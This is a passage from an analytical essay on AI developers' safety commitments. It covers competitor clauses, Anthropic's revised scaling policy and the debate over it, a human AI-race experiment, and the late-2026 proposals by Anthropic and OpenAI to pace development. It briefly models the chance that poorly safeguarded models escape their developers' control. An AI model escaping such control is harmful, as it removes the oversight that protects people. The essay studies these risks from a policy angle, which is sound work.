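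Even with perfect information, the argument depends on how easily people who want to misuse a model can switch to another. Suppose people make 300 dangerous attempts a year, 100 with each of the models from firms A, B and C. Strict safeguards let 1% of attempts succeed, and loose ones let 10%. Firm C loosens its safeguards, then A and B match it. The table shows the number of successful attempts each year.

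| | Nobody switches to C | Half of A's and B's misusers switch | All of them switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three firms are strict | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Only C is loose | 12 | 21 | 30 |
| A and B match C | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The companies' argument is correct only in the last column, where A and B add nothing by following C. If nobody switches, A and B add 18 successful attempts, twice as many as C did. Misusers may not switch to C's model because they don't know it is easier to exploit or because they find it harder to use. They may also get more help from combining several loosely guarded models than from using any one of them.

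The argument is even weaker for accidents. A model that gives bad medical advice harms more people if more people use it, regardless of what a competitor's model does. If each poorly protected model has a 1% chance of escaping its developer's control, the chance that at least one of two such models escapes is almost 2%.

Williams and colleagues also argue that competitor clauses could lower standards across the industry in two ways. In the example, the decline is sudden, because one firm's decision permits the other two to follow. Standards could also decline gradually. Suppose each firm starts with safeguards that let 1% of attempts succeed, and considers it harmless to be a tenth worse than its weakest rival. A moves to 1.1%, B to 1.21%, and C to 1.33%. After each firm has moved eight times, C lets almost 10% succeed, although each move left a firm only a tenth worse than its weakest rival.

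OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival would stop the gradual decline if all three firms had made it, because none could be the first to drop below the weakest firm's level. The promise would do much less to prevent a sudden decline, because A and B could still drop to just above C's level.

Liability may do more than companies' own rules to stop them from dropping safeguards. A developer that recognised a danger, installed safeguards against it and then removed them would find it hard to argue in court that the resulting harm was unforeseeable.

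### What Anthropic dropped and what it added

Anthropic had described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The third version (2026), in force from 24 February, no longer contains that commitment. Anthropic reasoned that total risk depends on every developer, and that if careful companies stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen".

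The company kept its existing biological and chemical safeguards. It moved more demanding measures, such as protecting model weights against most state-backed hackers, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow on its own. It also added risk reports, due every three to six months, that assess the overall danger from its models, including some it uses only internally. A new safety roadmap sets public goals that are not binding.

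Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the new policy reverses the default. Anthropic used to start from a high standard that it could lower if rivals did not meet it. Now it starts from a lower standard and will adopt a higher one if rivals do, or if it has a clear lead. An appendix to the policy sets out three promises about competitors, the first two of which apply only to models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams.

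- If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
- If every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their safety, and will delay if it has to.
- If a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

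Anthropic's promise to match safe competitors applies only if every competitor is safe. If it had five competitors, each with an independent 80% chance of having strong safeguards, the chance that all five had them would be only 33%. Anthropic would also need strong evidence about all five, so one careless or secretive company could release it from the promise.

Anthropic's promise to copy better safeguards is unusual because it commits the company to social learning. Anthropic must respond to evidence that a safeguard reduces risk, regardless of how many rivals use it. But Anthropic judges both the evidence and the cost, so the promise is hard for anyone else to enforce.

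### The debate over the pause commitment

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, did not see it as a reluctant concession. He thought the old policy pressured staff to find models harmless and required some security measures that were unachievable without a pause, possibly one lasting years. He also doubted that pausing alone would prompt anyone to act, because a company that paused while tests left the danger unclear could seem to be raising a false alarm.

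Williams and Freund at first disliked the change but came to support it on balance. In their view, Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it but used the competitor clause to avoid it, or dropped it openly. They preferred dropping it openly, because a company that plans to use such a clause is tempted to argue that it adds little to the risk. They also valued the new reports, especially those on internal models.

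Williams and Freund worried mainly that Anthropic had become more likely to release a dangerous model. Breaking the old promise would have attracted public scrutiny, and keeping it would have been a costly and therefore believable warning. A report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptable and then explains why it is going ahead will not have the same effect. They were less worried than some others because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

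Other critics felt misled. Some had understood from Anthropic's staff that the policy was binding, and said people had made career decisions on that basis. Karnofsky replied that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, but accepted that the company was responsible for giving the impression of a firmer commitment. The critics' objection still holds, because a promise offers little protection if the company can rewrite it when it becomes hard to keep.

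Some also feared that rivals would treat the change as permission to weaken their own promises. OpenAI's conduct that summer does not support this, since its pause in training and its later proposal for safety cases were closer to the commitment Anthropic had dropped than to the policy that replaced it. But OpenAI was responding to the Hugging Face breach, so its conduct is weak evidence of what it would have done without the breach.

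Williams and Freund also argued that a company that blames a collective problem should push harder for a collective solution. Anthropic has since done so. In June it called for a coordinated, verifiable way to slow or pause development if AI begins to improve itself too fast, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. In November Dario Amodei proposed a law that would hold all developers to much the same rule Anthropic had dropped, by blocking the training or release of models that pass certain thresholds unless safety has improved to match.

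### Losing interest or losing ground

A firm that gives up a safety practice after its rivals do may be following a fad to its end. It may also be matching them strategically, because the practice has become too expensive to keep alone. Suppose a firm keeps a safeguard as long as

B > C + rL

where B is what the safeguard is worth to the firm in trust, recruitment and avoided lawsuits, C is what it costs to run, r is the share of rivals without it, and L is the business the firm would lose if no rival had it.

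A filter might have B = 10, C = 2 and L = 4. Even if every rival drops its filter, the total cost is 6, which is less than B, so the firm keeps its own. A pause takes much more business away from the firm, so it might have B = 10, C = 4 and L = 12. The firm will keep its promise to pause only while fewer than half its rivals lack such a promise. If a law binds everyone, r is zero and the firm will keep both commitments.

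When a fad fades, a firm benefits less from the practice because customers and recruits stop admiring it. The firm will eventually drop even a cheap filter, and if a law required the filter, the firm would just resent the expense. We should therefore see developers drop only their expensive promises if they are strategically matching rivals, but drop the cheap ones too if a fad is ending.

Anthropic's rewrite looks much more like strategic matching. Anthropic gave up the promise that could have set it back most, kept its filters, added reports that do little to help a competitor overtake it, and asked for binding rules. But a company that simply wanted to escape a burdensome promise could do the same and blame its rivals. A better test will come if those rivals adopt strong safeguards and Anthropic has to decide whether to restore the promise.

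### An AI race in the laboratory

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people respond to a rival's risk-taking. They paired volunteers online and asked each to run a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. Safe moved a company forward by one step and Unsafe by one and a half. Unsafe also paid more in that round, whatever the opponent did:

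| | Opponent chooses Safe | Opponent chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

Races lasted at least five rounds. After the fifth round and each later one, there was a 20% chance that the race would end, so races averaged nine rounds. The company in front at the end won 100 points, which were shared if companies tied. But the winner risked a setback that wiped out everything it had earned. For a company that had chosen Unsafe in every round, the chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. The chance was proportionally lower for companies that had chosen Unsafe less often.

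The researchers registered two predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. Players did not act more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and those who were more cautious about gambles in a separate task did not act significantly more safely in the race. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices by 338 people.

An opponent's last move was the best predictor of what a player did next. If a player was level in the race and had last chosen Safe, their odds of choosing Unsafe were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high when the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. That would raise a 50% chance to about 65%.

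The evidence that falling behind made players reckless is weaker, despite the paper's title. When both players had last chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead cut that player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimates imply that a bigger lead made another Unsafe choice slightly more likely. Players seem to have reacted more consistently to their opponents' choices than to whether they were ahead or behind.

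Players in the experiment did not choose opponents who resembled them, which gives it an advantage over most evidence on real companies. But it still does not prove that players copied their opponents. An aggressive player might provoke an opponent into choosing Unsafe, then choose Unsafe again as they would have done anyway. Controlling for each player's first move, which partly indicates how aggressive they are, hardly changed the result. Fernández Domingos and Han still describe it as an exploratory association.

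The rules also rewarded risk-taking heavily. In a nine-round race between two players who always choose Safe, each earns 59 points. If one of them chooses Unsafe just once, that player wins the whole prize, with a 10% chance of a setback in the riskiest version of the game. The expected payoff is

0.9 × (8 + 2.4 + 100) = 99 points

In the experiment, a player who lost the race faced no setback, so taking risks carried almost no penalty for someone far behind. A real developer that is behind can still cause an accident, which may harm other people. The results are therefore better evidence that people match a rival's choices than a guide to how often AI companies will take risks.

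Players were also more likely to switch to Safe after an opponent had chosen it. In a computer model of the game, players who always chose Unsafe did best when the maximum risk was 10%. At 90%, the best strategy was to start with Safe and then copy the opponent. Careful rivals may be enough to keep a developer careful if it expects to bear most of the harm from its own accidents.

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven AI models play the same game. Models that chose Unsafe about equally often responded quite differently to their opponents, and some could state the rules but lost track of the race. AI players are therefore a poor substitute for people in studies of this kind.

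### The announcements of 30 November 2026

In September, Anthropic's chief executive called for developers to slow the improvement of AI so that safety work could keep up (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had responded favourably, but objected that the call came from the company winning the race. A leader has less to lose from a general slowdown than the companies trying to catch it.

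On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had, on its own, postponed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to safety projects. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Anthropic also waits 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones.

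Amodei said no particular incident had caused the delay, so it was neither a direct response to an accident nor an attempt to match a rival's new safeguard. It was also a smaller sacrifice than the pause Anthropic had once promised, because it had a planned end and customers could still use the company's existing models. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Anthropic had raised $81 billion in its stock market debut 11 days earlier, so it could afford the delay. Amodei still described halting AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable".

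On the same day, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI should exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show at each threshold that their safeguards were adequate before going further. The proposal probably appeared within hours of Amodei's essay. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, covered the essay just after 14:00 UTC, and Israel National News' report on the proposal, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), is stamped 22:02, with no time zone.

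OpenAI had the idea before Amodei's essay, though the timing of its proposal suggests a reply. In September, OpenAI called for shared measurements and international standards in *Building standards for the next phase of AI* (OpenAI, 2026). Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits for the whole industry a week before the essay, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). If Anthropic influenced OpenAI that day, it more likely affected the timing of OpenAI's proposal than its content.

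The two companies also acted differently. Anthropic announced a delay that did not depend on what other developers did, along with its proposals for a law. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises OpenAI's central proposal as rules that several developers would share, because one that holds back alone can fall behind. OpenAI added that it had already paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, which put it at some competitive disadvantage. Its argument for shared rules closely resembles the one Anthropic gave in February for dropping its pause commitment.

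Amodei expects rivals to copy good practices partly because they compete for staff. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down about the responsible practice that attracted them to Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice. If he is right, the rivals are imitating in the strict sense, because they learn that the practice attracts recruits, not that it makes AI safer.

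Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this effect but warns that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise whatever it is known for, and its rivals may then overestimate how much recruits care. He also objects that Anthropic pulls its rivals into a race for more capable AI as well as a race for better safeguards.

OpenAI's proposal could make it easier for companies to match one another's caution. It suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests to decide when a model has reached a threshold. Published scores would give each company a better idea of how capable its rivals' models are, which companies with competitor clauses now have to guess. A common measure is also less likely to violate antitrust law than an agreement to delay. But OpenAI hasn't specified the threshold, so developers can't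 yet tell when they would have to stop.
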